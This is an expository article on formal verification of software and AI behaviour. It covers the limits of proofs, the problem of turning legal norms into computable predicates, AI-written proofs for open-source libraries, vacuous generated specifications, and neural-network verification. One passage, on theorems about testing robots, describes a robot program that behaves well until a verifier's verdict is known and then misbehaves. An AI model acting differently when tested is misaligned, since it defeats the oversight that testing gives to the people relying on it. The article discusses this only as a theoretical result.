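# Formal verification of AI behaviour and the translation of norms into checkable predicates

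## What a formal proof about behaviour establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification in every case the model covers. A specification is a requirement written in a language with exactly defined meaning, such as a formal logic. Unlike testing, which checks only some inputs, a proof covers every input the model allows, including those nobody thought to try. Chip designers use formal verification routinely, and programmers have used it widely to find software bugs and security holes.

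The requirements in that work are often easy to state exactly. For instance, a program must never write outside its own memory. People expect AI systems to follow norms stated in ordinary language, such as that a car should keep a safe distance, a lending model should be fair, and a care robot should do no harm. Before anyone can prove that a system obeys such a norm, someone has to translate it into a condition that a computer can test. The translation may lose part of the norm's meaning or add something that the people who set the norm never intended. Examining the parts of a verification result helps show where this can happen.

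### Model, specification and proof

Suppose a small program controls the barrier at the entrance to a public park. A sensor sends the program a reading v, which is 1 for a vehicle and 0 for anything else, and the program opens the barrier or keeps it shut. The park authority wants to keep vehicles out.

The model describes the barrier and its surroundings mathematically. At each tick of a clock, a reading arrives, the program computes, and the barrier takes its position before the next tick. The specification is a formula: at every time t, if v(t) = 1, then barrier(t) = shut. The proof shows that no sequence of readings, of any length, leads to a state where v is 1 and the barrier is open. A person could write this proof by hand. For larger systems, engineers use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. It searches for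 a sequence that violates the specification and either returns one as a counterexample or proves that none exists. Alternatively, engineers write the proof in a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, which checks every step.

A formal proof about behaviour applies to a model of the system, so it doesn't cover faults the model leaves out, such as a jammed motor or mud on the sensor. The surroundings make proof harder than the machine does. If a model of road traffic lets other drivers do anything, some could crash into the car whatever it does, so the car can't be proved safe. Engineers therefore add assumptions about drivers, and the result holds only where real drivers behave as assumed.

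The proof does not show that the specification's variable v is 1 exactly when a vehicle stands at the gate. Linking a symbol to something a system can measure is called grounding, and it happens before the proof starts. The proof also does not show that the authority asked for the right thing, since a program that never opens the barrier satisfies the formula.

A proof establishes only that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. An engineer who mistakenly writes into the model that v is always 0 and also sometimes 1 can prove the requirement for any program, because everything follows from a contradiction. Logicians call such a proof vacuous, meaning that it is valid but not useful, either because its assumptions cannot hold or because its conclusion is too weak, as with the barrier that never opens.

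### Three contrasts with one name

Writers on verification often say that computers handle syntax but miss semantics. This can refer to any of three contrasts, and a computer's limits are different for each.

A program's text is distinct from what the program computes. For example, "return n + n" and "return 2 × n" are different texts that compute the same function. A computer can easily check whether a text contains a loop, but it is much harder to determine whether the program ever finishes, which is a fact about its behaviour.

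A formula can be well formed without being true. "Every number is greater than itself" is grammatical in the language of arithmetic, but false. Proof is a way of reaching truths by rule, but it does not reach all of them. Gödel's incompleteness theorem states that if a formal system is consistent, contains basic arithmetic, and has axioms that an algorithm can list, then some true sentences have no proof in it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) infers that an AI system may be safe even if its designers' chosen framework contains no proof that it is. That is correct, but the theorem gives no reason to think that any particular safety claim is unprovable.

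A formal translation can compile without being faithful, that is, without having the same meaning as the original text. Someone who wants to formalise "no vehicle enters the park" might write ∀x (Vehicle(x) ∧ ¬Enters(x)). Every tool will accept this formula, but it means that everything in the world is a vehicle and that nothing enters the park. The correct version has → in place of ∧. A faithful translation keeps the meaning of the text even when the text is itself mistaken. Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language, now usually by a language model, can produce the same kind of error. No algorithm can prove outright that a translation is faithful, because the English sentence is not a mathematical object.

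### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved the best-known impossibility result about verification. Let P be a set of computable functions, including partial ones, whose programs run forever on some inputs. Call P non-trivial if it contains some computable functions but not all. For any non-trivial P, no algorithm can always decide correctly, from the text of an arbitrary program, whether the function it computes belongs to P.

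The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm decides the halting problem, which asks whether a given program a ever stops when run on a given input i. Suppose P had a decider D. A program that loops forever on every input computes the function that is nowhere defined. Assume that this function lacks P (if it has P, the same argument works with the complement of P). Since P is non-trivial, some program g has it. We can then write a program t that, on any input n, runs a on i, discards the result, and runs g on n. If a halts on i, then t computes exactly what g computes, so t has P. If a never halts on i, then t never runs g and computes the nowhere-defined function, so t lacks P. Running D on the text of t would therefore determine whether a halts on i. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every a and i, so D cannot exist.

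The construction is the same whether P is "computes squares" or "never outputs an insult". In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply it to AI using a judge function J(i, o), which returns true or false for an output o given an input i. No verifier can decide, for every possible AI model, whether J returns true for all of its outputs.

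Rice's theorem does not apply directly to robots, because their programs are not supposed to halt. They respond to the world within a bounded time and keep doing so indefinitely. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) shows that an observer who inspects a robot's program and watches it work cannot always tell whether it will keep to given rules of law or ethics. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) gives a cleaner version of this result, as an analogue of Rice's theorem.

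In that version, a robot repeatedly reads a situation s and produces a behaviour b, generating an endless stream of pairs (s, b). A property P is a set of such streams, and a robot satisfies P if every stream it can generate belongs to the set. Suppose first that a robot that always stays idle satisfies P. Take a robot N that violates P, and build a new robot that stays idle while a background process simulates some Turing machine, a few steps per cycle. If the simulated machine halts, the new robot starts to behave as N. The new robot violates P exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given robot satisfies P would solve the halting problem. Under some norms, idleness is itself a violation, as it might be under a duty to rescue, so the construction instead uses a compliant robot that becomes idle when the machine halts.

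The argument requires P to be what Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call regular: a violation is still a violation if idling precedes it, and idleness that breaks the norm still breaks it if activity precedes it. They say that ethical and legal conduct easily meet this condition. Many norms do, but a rule that a robot must wait ten cycles after it is switched on before it moves does not, because adding ten idle cycles before a violation would make the behaviour compliant. The argument also requires robots that can carry out any computation, on board or through a remote server. If the machines have a fixed, finite number of states and the properties are of the same simple kind, the question is decidable.

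A second theorem in the same paper is about testing. The verifier may read the robot's program, steer the robot through any finite trial, and use any deterministic method, even one that no computer could carry out. The verifier still fails, because someone can write a robot program that behaves well until the verdict is in and then behaves badly if the verdict was "yes". The argument doesn't apply if the tester keeps the verdict from the robot.

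### What verifiers do instead

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly answers yes or no, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. It does not rule out methods that relax any of these requirements, for example by answering "unknown" for some programs.

The most common way to handle undecidability is to let the verifier return "unknown". Termination provers, for example, search for a quantity that decreases with every pass through a loop and cannot decrease forever. Finding one proves that the loop ends, but if the search fails, the prover may return "unknown". Such tools have proved termination for Windows device drivers of moderate size, although the problem is undecidable in general. Their practical value depends on how often they return "unknown" for the programs people actually write.

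The question is also decidable for finite systems. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops. If its input is L bits long, a verifier could in principle run all 2^L inputs past the judge. This is impractical for large inputs, since a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 14.4 million bits. With loops, the question can become undecidable again. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker has no guaranteed stopping point, so developers impose a maximum length. But that limit does not bound an agent program that calls the model repeatedly, so Melo and colleagues propose a hard limit on the steps of the whole system.

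Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness does not help in verifying a system that rewrites itself, because a guarantee would have to cover whichever finite configuration comes next. The objection rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed finite system is decidable, though often only with a prohibitive amount of computation. The objection therefore applies to a certificate meant to outlast all future changes. An operator who requires a new proof before each change needs only the fixed case, but must do the computation for every proof.

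Engineers can also accept only programs designed to be checked, instead of trying to check arbitrary ones. Compilers for statically typed languages do this on a small scale, rejecting any program they cannot show to be free of certain errors, even if the program is harmless. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts proven to have the required property, joined by operations that preserve it, and Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also recommend correctness by construction. A simple example is a filter in which a judge inspects each output before release. If the judge rejects an output, the system emits a harmless default that the judge is known to accept, so every released output passes, whatever the network inside is like. A governor of this sort checks one act at a time and never has to predict what the program will do, so Wiedermann and van Leeuwen go too far when they take their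 theorems to rule out "ethical governors", modules that keep a robot from unethical acts as it runs. Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues against general guarantees, describes the computational limits as worst-case results and allows that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

For norms, the more important point is that these theorems assume P is already defined as a set of functions or streams with an exact boundary. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann assume that engineers have already specified the legal and ethical requirements formally. Melo and colleagues assume a computable judge and remark that defining it is the main practical difficulty. Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether "ethical" or "safe" can be defined as such a set.

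### From an argument in words to a test

Norms usually come with reasons. A natural-language derivation is an argument in ordinary language that reaches a conclusion, here a theorem or a norm, from stated and unstated premises. For example: people come to the park to walk and rest; vehicles are noisy and can injure them; so no one may take a vehicle into the park. A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a given object, such as a program, an output or a trace (a record of what a system observed and did, in order). It is computable if an algorithm exists that always halts with the right yes or no. Getting from the derivation to a computable predicate takes five steps:

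1. Fix the vocabulary: the things, properties and relations that the formulas may mention.
2. Choose a logic, which settles how the rule can combine with exceptions and with other rules.
3. State the hidden premises on which the argument in words relied.
4. Define each term over observable data.
5. Find an algorithm that decides the resulting condition.

The park rule is the standard example in the philosophy of law. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, introduced it in a lecture published in 1958. Hart said the rule plainly forbids an automobile, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy automobiles. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with a harder case, in which some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, "in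 perfect working order", on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Later writers added more cases, and Schlag (1999), in *No Vehicles in the Park*, lists an ambulance among them.

Hart's rule forbids *taking* a vehicle into the park, something a person does at a particular moment. A formaliser might find it simpler to write In(x, t), "x is in the park at time t". With that vocabulary, if the truck counts as a vehicle, the memorial breaks the rule for as long as it stands there.

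**Logic.** A norm does not become false when someone breaks it, but in ordinary first-order logic "no vehicle enters" becomes false as soon as a car drives in. The formaliser can define a predicate for violations, or use a deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission. Exceptions can also make the rules inconsistent. "No vehicle may enter", "an ambulance is a vehicle" and "an ambulance on call may enter" contradict each other, so a classical proof from all three is vacuous. The rule must either state its exceptions or be defeasible, meaning that it holds unless an exception applies. Hart thought that legal rules always have an open "unless" clause whose contents nobody can list in advance. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks this is wrong as a claim about law in general, because a legal system may choose to accept some bad results to keep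 judges and police officers from rewriting its rules.

Fuller held that we rely on a rule's purpose even in easy cases. A noisy automobile must stay out whether the rule against vehicles in the park protects quiet or protects people walking there from injury, so nobody notices having consulted its purpose. The reliance on purpose becomes noticeable with the ambulance, because letting it in requires the premise that saving a life outweighs an hour's peace, which the original argument didn't contain. Both purposes would allow the truck, since a parked memorial neither makes noise nor runs anyone over, even though the rule's wording excludes it.

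Whether the truck is a vehicle depends on what "vehicle" means. Schauer describes a continuum from a tank with its moving parts welded fast to a working truck without its keys, and concedes that "vehicle" might require the ability to move. A dictionary is little help, because "means of conveyance" leaves "conveyance" to be defined. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart made the general point that rules of interpretation themselves use general words that need interpreting. For a computer to apply a rule, this chain of interpretation has to end in measurements.

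Suppose an authority has a sensor at a gate that records the mass of whatever arrives, whether a motor is running, and whether an emergency dispatcher has sent a code. The authority counts an entry as a violation if the mass is over 200 kilograms, the motor is on and no code has been sent.

A single pass through the trace can determine whether it contains such an entry, so the predicate is computable. The proof about the barrier needs no change because it doesn't depend on what v stands for.

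Under the formal version of Hart's rule against vehicles in the park, an ambulance with a code may enter, but a private car carrying a man who is bleeding to death may not. The truck proposed as a war memorial may be towed in with its engine off, but this does not resolve the dispute between the patriots who want it and the neighbours who call it an eyesore. For Hart's own doubtful case, a child's electric motor-car, the answer depends on a 200-kilogram threshold that somebody picked.

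Better sensors would not remove the difficulty. Hart used the term "open texture", borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, for the way general words leave their application to some new cases unsettled. Schauer distinguishes this from vagueness. "Bald" is already vague because some existing men are borderline cases. Open texture is the possibility that even a precise term will become vague when something unforeseen turns up, such as J. L. Austin's goldfinch, which meets every known criterion for a goldfinch and then explodes. Hart traced the problem to two human limits. Legislators do not know every future combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. Legislators who banned vehicles for the sake of quiet, for example, had not yet weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car.

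A term can also be exact and measurable and still give the wrong result. Fuller imagined two men charged under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and gently snoring at three in the morning while he waited for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Schauer observes that sleep is a physiological state, which makes this a clearer example than the truck. A sensor could detect sleep reliably, but a system that relied on it would fine the passenger and release the other man.

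Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, found that ordinary people interpret such rules differently depending on the conditions in which they judge them. People in conditions that favoured a spontaneous answer let a rule's moral purpose influence them, while those in more analytic conditions kept closer to the text. The difference appeared within individuals as well as between them. A formaliser who polls the public to make a formula match ordinary understanding may therefore get a different definition of "vehicle" depending on how long the respondents have to think.

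The vocabulary of AI regulation has the same problem. In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) examined existing attempts to formalise the principles behind the European Union's AI Act and found no explicit, unambiguous definitions of terms such as transparency. They propose a shared language that links what the parts of a system do to the principles they support or endanger, but say it should not serve as a guarantee of correctness.

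A computable predicate fixes the meaning of a rule before cases arise. Hart called this practice formalism, and the complaint against it was that it settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Schauer's defence of a moderate formalism, that fixed rules are predictable and take discretion away from officials who might use it badly, also applies to machines. How well this works depends on the norm. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart observed that rules work well where one easily identified feature nearly always outweighs everything else, as with killing, or where people mainly need some convention, as with the side of the road to drive on. They work badly for "due care" or a "fair rate", where Hart noted that a legislature may do better to set a general standard and leave the details to a body that knows the industry.

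## What it means to call a program verified

A program should not crash, whatever input it receives. This norm is among the easiest to state exactly, because a crash is an event inside the machine and everyone can agree on whether it happened. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced that Claude had proved that parts of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse, satisfy a norm of this kind. The motive, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), is that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. Verification could prove that code has none, but it used to take experts years.

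### How fuzz tests became theorems

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to one part of the library. The entry point for an image library, for example, might treat the bytes as a picture file and try to decode them. Programmers can also add assertions, which are conditions that should hold at a given line, such as the picture's width being greater than zero. If an assertion fails, the program stops with an error.

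A fuzz test therefore already contains most of a specification. It settles which code runs, what the input is and which outcomes count as failures. But a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs, since there are more than 2^500,000,000 different strings of bytes shorter than 64 megabytes. Anthropic and Theorem kept the expected outcome of each test and extended it to all of them:

For every input b smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program, when run on b in the model, exits normally.

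Exiting normally means that the program finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, confirmed them. Rice's theorem did not rule this out, because Claude did not have to succeed on every program. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the programs for which Claude found no proof.

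The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because Rocq has checked them. But a person who wants to know what Claude proved has to read the theorem statement and the model of the machine.

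Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the allotted memory) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Attempting a proof is a good way to find such errors because a false theorem has no proof, and the point where the attempt fails often indicates which input breaks the program. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof covers only the repaired version, so it gives no assurance to users who still run the old one.

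The model covers only some of the conditions in which people use these libraries. It describes a RISC-V processor, a fixed memory budget, the behaviour of Linux, and a single-threaded program that runs from one self-contained file. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code while a program runs) and misbehaving hardware among the risks that the proofs do not cover. Most laptops and phones have other kinds of processor, so they run a different compiled version of each library. The guarantee also covers only the chosen entry points, and EconoTimes notes that it does not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

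The property is weak, because an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it unless an assertion ruled that out.

An older project verified a much smaller program more thoroughly. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which divides memory and processor time among programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof in Isabelle that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification of the kernel requires. That specification describes the effect of every call a program can make to the kernel, so the proof establishes what seL4 does as well as what it never does. The work took about 20 person-years and some 200,000 lines of proof. The proof depends on the compiler, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the hardware being correct, whereas Claude's proofs apply directly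 to the compiled code.

A kernel suits formal verification. Its designers decide what it is for, and the terms in its specification, such as "thread" and "page of memory", refer to things inside the computer, so identifying them requires no sensors.

### How much interpretation a property needs

Memory safety can be defined the same way for nearly any program. Every address the program reads or writes must lie in a block of memory that has been allocated to it and not yet freed. This definition refers only to the state of the machine, so a checker doesn't need to know whether the program plays chess or calculates wages.

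Other bugs are visible only to someone who knows what the program is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website may apply the same discount code twice without any error. This is a bug only if the shop meant each customer to use the code once, and the machine's state doesn't record that intention.

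Some programs have a purpose that fits on one line. The developers of Lean (2026) give a theorem about zlib, a widely used format for compressing data:

decompress(compress(data)) = data, provided that the data fit within the output limit.

Almost anyone who uses compression would accept this requirement, and it takes no expertise to read, but it is incomplete. Two functions that copy their input unchanged would satisfy it, because it does not require the compressed data to be smaller. It also does not require that other zlib software be able to read the result. Stating that requirement takes a definition of the format, which is given in an English document called RFC 1950. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, so someone or something first had to turn the document into formulas.

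The same project produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. Python's official reference is an English text, so the formal semantics that the proof takes as given could be wrong even if the proof is right. The project used ordinary testing to check the semantics, running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both the new interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

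A good specification also doesn't cover code outside the formal model. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The theorem about compression was true, but the program people would run had a memory bug.

### Programs written from English descriptions

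Many people now describe a task in English and let a language model write the program. A model can also write a formal specification of the task and a proof that the program meets it. The verifier checks the program against the specification, but it cannot check whether the specification matches the English description.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined how much such proofs establish. They worked with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer can attach a postcondition to a function, a statement of what must be true of its result, and the verifier uses an SMT solver to try to prove it. Developers usually report one number, the share of programs that the verifier accepts. Vempaty and colleagues replace it with three measures:

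- **Acceptance:** does the verifier accept the program?
- **Binding:** does the program have a postcondition that mentions at least one predicate or function defined in the separate specification file?
- **Fidelity:** does the specification capture what the user asked for?

The second measure is a mechanical check on names, which takes less than a hundredth of a second. The third can't be computed directly, so it is estimated with tests.

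They illustrate the difference with the task "return the maximum of a list of numbers". In one version, the specification file defines a strong predicate, MaxCorrect, but the program has no postcondition, so Dafny accepts the program after proving only routine facts, such as that it terminates. In the other version, the postcondition mentions MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes both the verifier and the check on names.

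To see how often programs lack this connection, Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 method by Yue Li, Georg Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula. In this method, a model writes Dafny code and a tool translates it into Python. Vempaty's team generated ten programs for each task in three collections of programming exercises. The best known collection, HumanEval, has 164 short tasks.

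| Exercises | Programs the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition that names something in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The prompt largely explains this. Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula's prompt shows the model an example function without a postcondition, followed by the results expected for a few particular inputs. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues criticise the practice of summing up the method by its acceptance rate, not the method itself, which does what its designers intended. Most of the programs were correct, with 92.6% passing HumanEval's standard tests, but the proofs did little to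 establish that.

Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. A function that doubles a number might have the postcondition "the result equals 2 × x", which fully specifies the result but fails the check because it mentions no predicate from another file. A postcondition can also pass by naming a predicate that is true of everything. The 1.9% figure therefore reflects a convention about where to put specifications as well as how much they require of the program. The stronger evidence is that 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs have no postcondition, so Dafny proved no general statement about their results.

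For the third measure, they used their own system, VCG, which writes Dafny and translates it into Rust. VCG certifies a component only if it passes the check on names. On 208 basic tasks, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts were fully verified, but 124 of those (11.48%) failed tests the system had not seen. On 687 harder tasks from a benchmark called VeriContest, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.82%) failed. These failures may be due to weak specifications, the most obvious explanation, but Vempaty and colleagues point out that they could also come from the translation into Rust, the software that runs the tests, or mistakes in the tests.

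Passing the tests did not show that a program's specification was good, either. The 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed went through further checks, one of which turns the postcondition into a small program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed all of these checks. All these results come from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they don't show how often other models write empty specifications.

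### Checking one specification against another

If someone has already written a correct specification for a task, a verifier can compare a new specification with it. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A Verus specification of a function has a precondition P, which defines the inputs the function accepts, and a postcondition Q, which defines what the function guarantees about its output. The verifier proves that whenever P holds of the input and the function finishes, Q holds of the output.

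A proof that a function meets its specification is vacuous if the precondition P is always false, because the function then accepts no input and the guarantee never applies, or if the postcondition Q is always true, because every output satisfies it. Verus can detect both cases by trying to prove that P is equivalent to "false" or Q to "true".

Subtler gaps require a reference specification, with precondition P₀ and postcondition Q₀. Wang and colleagues have Verus attempt four proofs:

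1. P₀ ⇒ P: the new specification accepts every input that the reference accepts.
2. Q ⇒ Q₀: it guarantees at least as much about the output.
3. P ⇒ P₀: it accepts no other inputs.
4. Q₀ ⇒ Q: it guarantees no more about the output.

If all four proofs succeed, the two specifications are equivalent. In one example, a function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated postcondition requires the result to have the minimum length but omits the requirement that it come from the collection, so it allows the answer [9] for the collection {[1, 2], [3]}. The second proof fails, while the other three succeed.

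Wang and colleagues applied these checks, along with tests on sample inputs and outputs, to 13,716 programs that five language models wrote for 762 tasks. Only 42.3% of the programs that Verus accepted passed all the checks. The sample tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted programs, and of those that passed the tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Some of the rest may also be equivalent, because a failed proof attempt does not establish a difference. Generation methods with higher acceptance rates did not consistently produce better specifications, so a developer who picks a method by its acceptance rate may pick the one that produces the loosest specifications.

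Some of the references also had mistakes. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of the 762 for review because they looked suspicious, and the review found that 36 were probably defective. The other references are probably better. One of the defective references lacked a guarantee it should have had. Once they restored it, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed the comparison for that task turned out to be equivalent to the reference, so most of those failures came from the reference and not from the models.

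Verification can also go wrong because the model of the system is wrong. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write a model of a system from its real code. They have to describe eleven pieces of software, mostly from operating systems and databases that run on many machines, in TLA⁺, a formal language for systems in which many things happen at the same time.

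The simplest example is a spinlock, which stops two threads of a program from using the same data at once. A thread that finds the lock taken keeps trying until the lock is free. The TLA⁺ version needs a variable for the lock, a variable for what each thread is doing, and three actions: start trying, acquire the lock, and release it. The property to check is that at most one thread holds the lock at any time.

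Cheng and colleagues score a model on whether it is grammatical, runs without errors, conforms to the real code, and satisfies properties such as the one about the lock. To measure conformance, they add logging to the real software, run it, and check whether each trace matches a path through the model. A language model often uses different names for variables and actions than the code does, so a second language model matches the two sets of names. This matching is a small example of grounding, and Cheng and colleagues found it reliable in their experience.

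Each of the last two scores detects a failure that the other misses. A model in which anything can happen would match every trace, but it would let two threads hold the lock at once. Two threads would never hold the lock together in a model where nothing happens, but that model would match no trace of a working lock.

The language models of 2025 did well on small systems such as the spinlock. They did much worse on large ones, such as the code that servers running the Etcd database use to agree on a shared record, and few of their descriptions conformed closely to the real software. Language models have improved greatly since then. But better conformance would not settle what the software ought to do, because an accurate description of faulty code includes the fault. The required properties must come from elsewhere, and SysMoBench used properties supplied by its developers.

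### Do cheap proofs make specification the hard part?

Proofs now take much less time and effort to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes using Claude to produce a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about 96 hours, with little human involvement. Its author had previously spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) gives three reasons why engineers have become interested in verification: AI makes it easier, AI leaves programmers with code they do not understand, and once writing programs is fast, the remaining gains are in making sure they are correct.

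In the late 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against verification partly on the grounds that what people want from a program starts out informal, so the step from there to a formal specification must also be informal. Making proofs easier does not answer this objection. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes a similar point about an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise a software toolkit and received 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and that the method finds bugs very well, but they say it does not yet show whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Both work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, though the results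 from Dafny and Verus also support their view.

However, specifications often take little work to write too. The 123-library project took its specifications from tests that programmers had already written, one definition of memory safety applies to millions of programs, and the zlib theorem is one line long. Easier proofs can also help with specifications, since Verus compares two specifications by the same methods it uses to check a program, and a failed proof can expose a mistake in the requirement as easily as one in the code. The difficulty has therefore shifted from proof to specification least for requirements that many programs share. The shift is greatest for requirements particular to one user, such as the shop with the discount code, because they have no earlier specification to reuse or compare with.

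Some of the disagreement is about the word "verified". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but finds little reassurance in the label "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* objects to the assumption that machine-written work cannot be sloppy if it is formal.

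This became a commercial dispute in February 2026, when Symbolic Software, a security firm, published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Symbolic Software says in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) that Cryspen responded by closing its proposed fixes and accusing it of bad faith. Cryspen replied publicly a week after the disclosure. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that a company should explain what it has verified, against which specifications and on what assumptions, and resist simplifying this for a larger audience. Cryspen had begun revising its documentation accordingly that week.

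## Proving properties of neural networks

A person can read the C code of seL4, and a programmer wrote each line for a reason. A neural network is also a program, but it consists mostly of numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the values to the next layer. Training sets the weights, so nobody can say what a particular weight is for. A proof about a network therefore usually treats the whole network as one large formula. It shows that whenever the input lies in a given region, the output meets a given condition.

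### Collision advice for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first used a table of more than 2 gigabytes to match sensor measurements to advice. That size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that simulations cannot rule out bad advice for inputs between those tested.

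Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the drone's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The network has 300 units in six layers between input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the values in the layer before it and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is called active if z is positive, so that it outputs z unchanged, and inactive if it outputs 0.

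One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. As a specification, it has two parts:

- **Input region:** the distance is 1,500 to 1,800 feet, the direction is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite), the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.
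- **Output condition:** the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

Someone had to choose these numbers, and they make the property much narrower than the English sentence. Two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second from 1,800 feet apart would meet in under a second if they were at the same height. The property doesn't cover an intruder that is straight ahead but 2,000 feet away.

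Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, searches the region for a violation, here an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Without the ReLUs, this would be a set of linear inequalities, which the standard simplex algorithm solves efficiently. A solver could treat each ReLU as two linear cases, active and inactive, but 300 units give 2^300 combinations, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex instead gives each unit two variables, one for the input sum z and one for the output, and at first allows the output to differ from max(0, z). It then repeatedly finds a unit where they differ and repairs it. It splits the problem into a unit's two cases only after that unit has needed five repairs. Often it had to split on only about 10% of the units, because the bounds it derived determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

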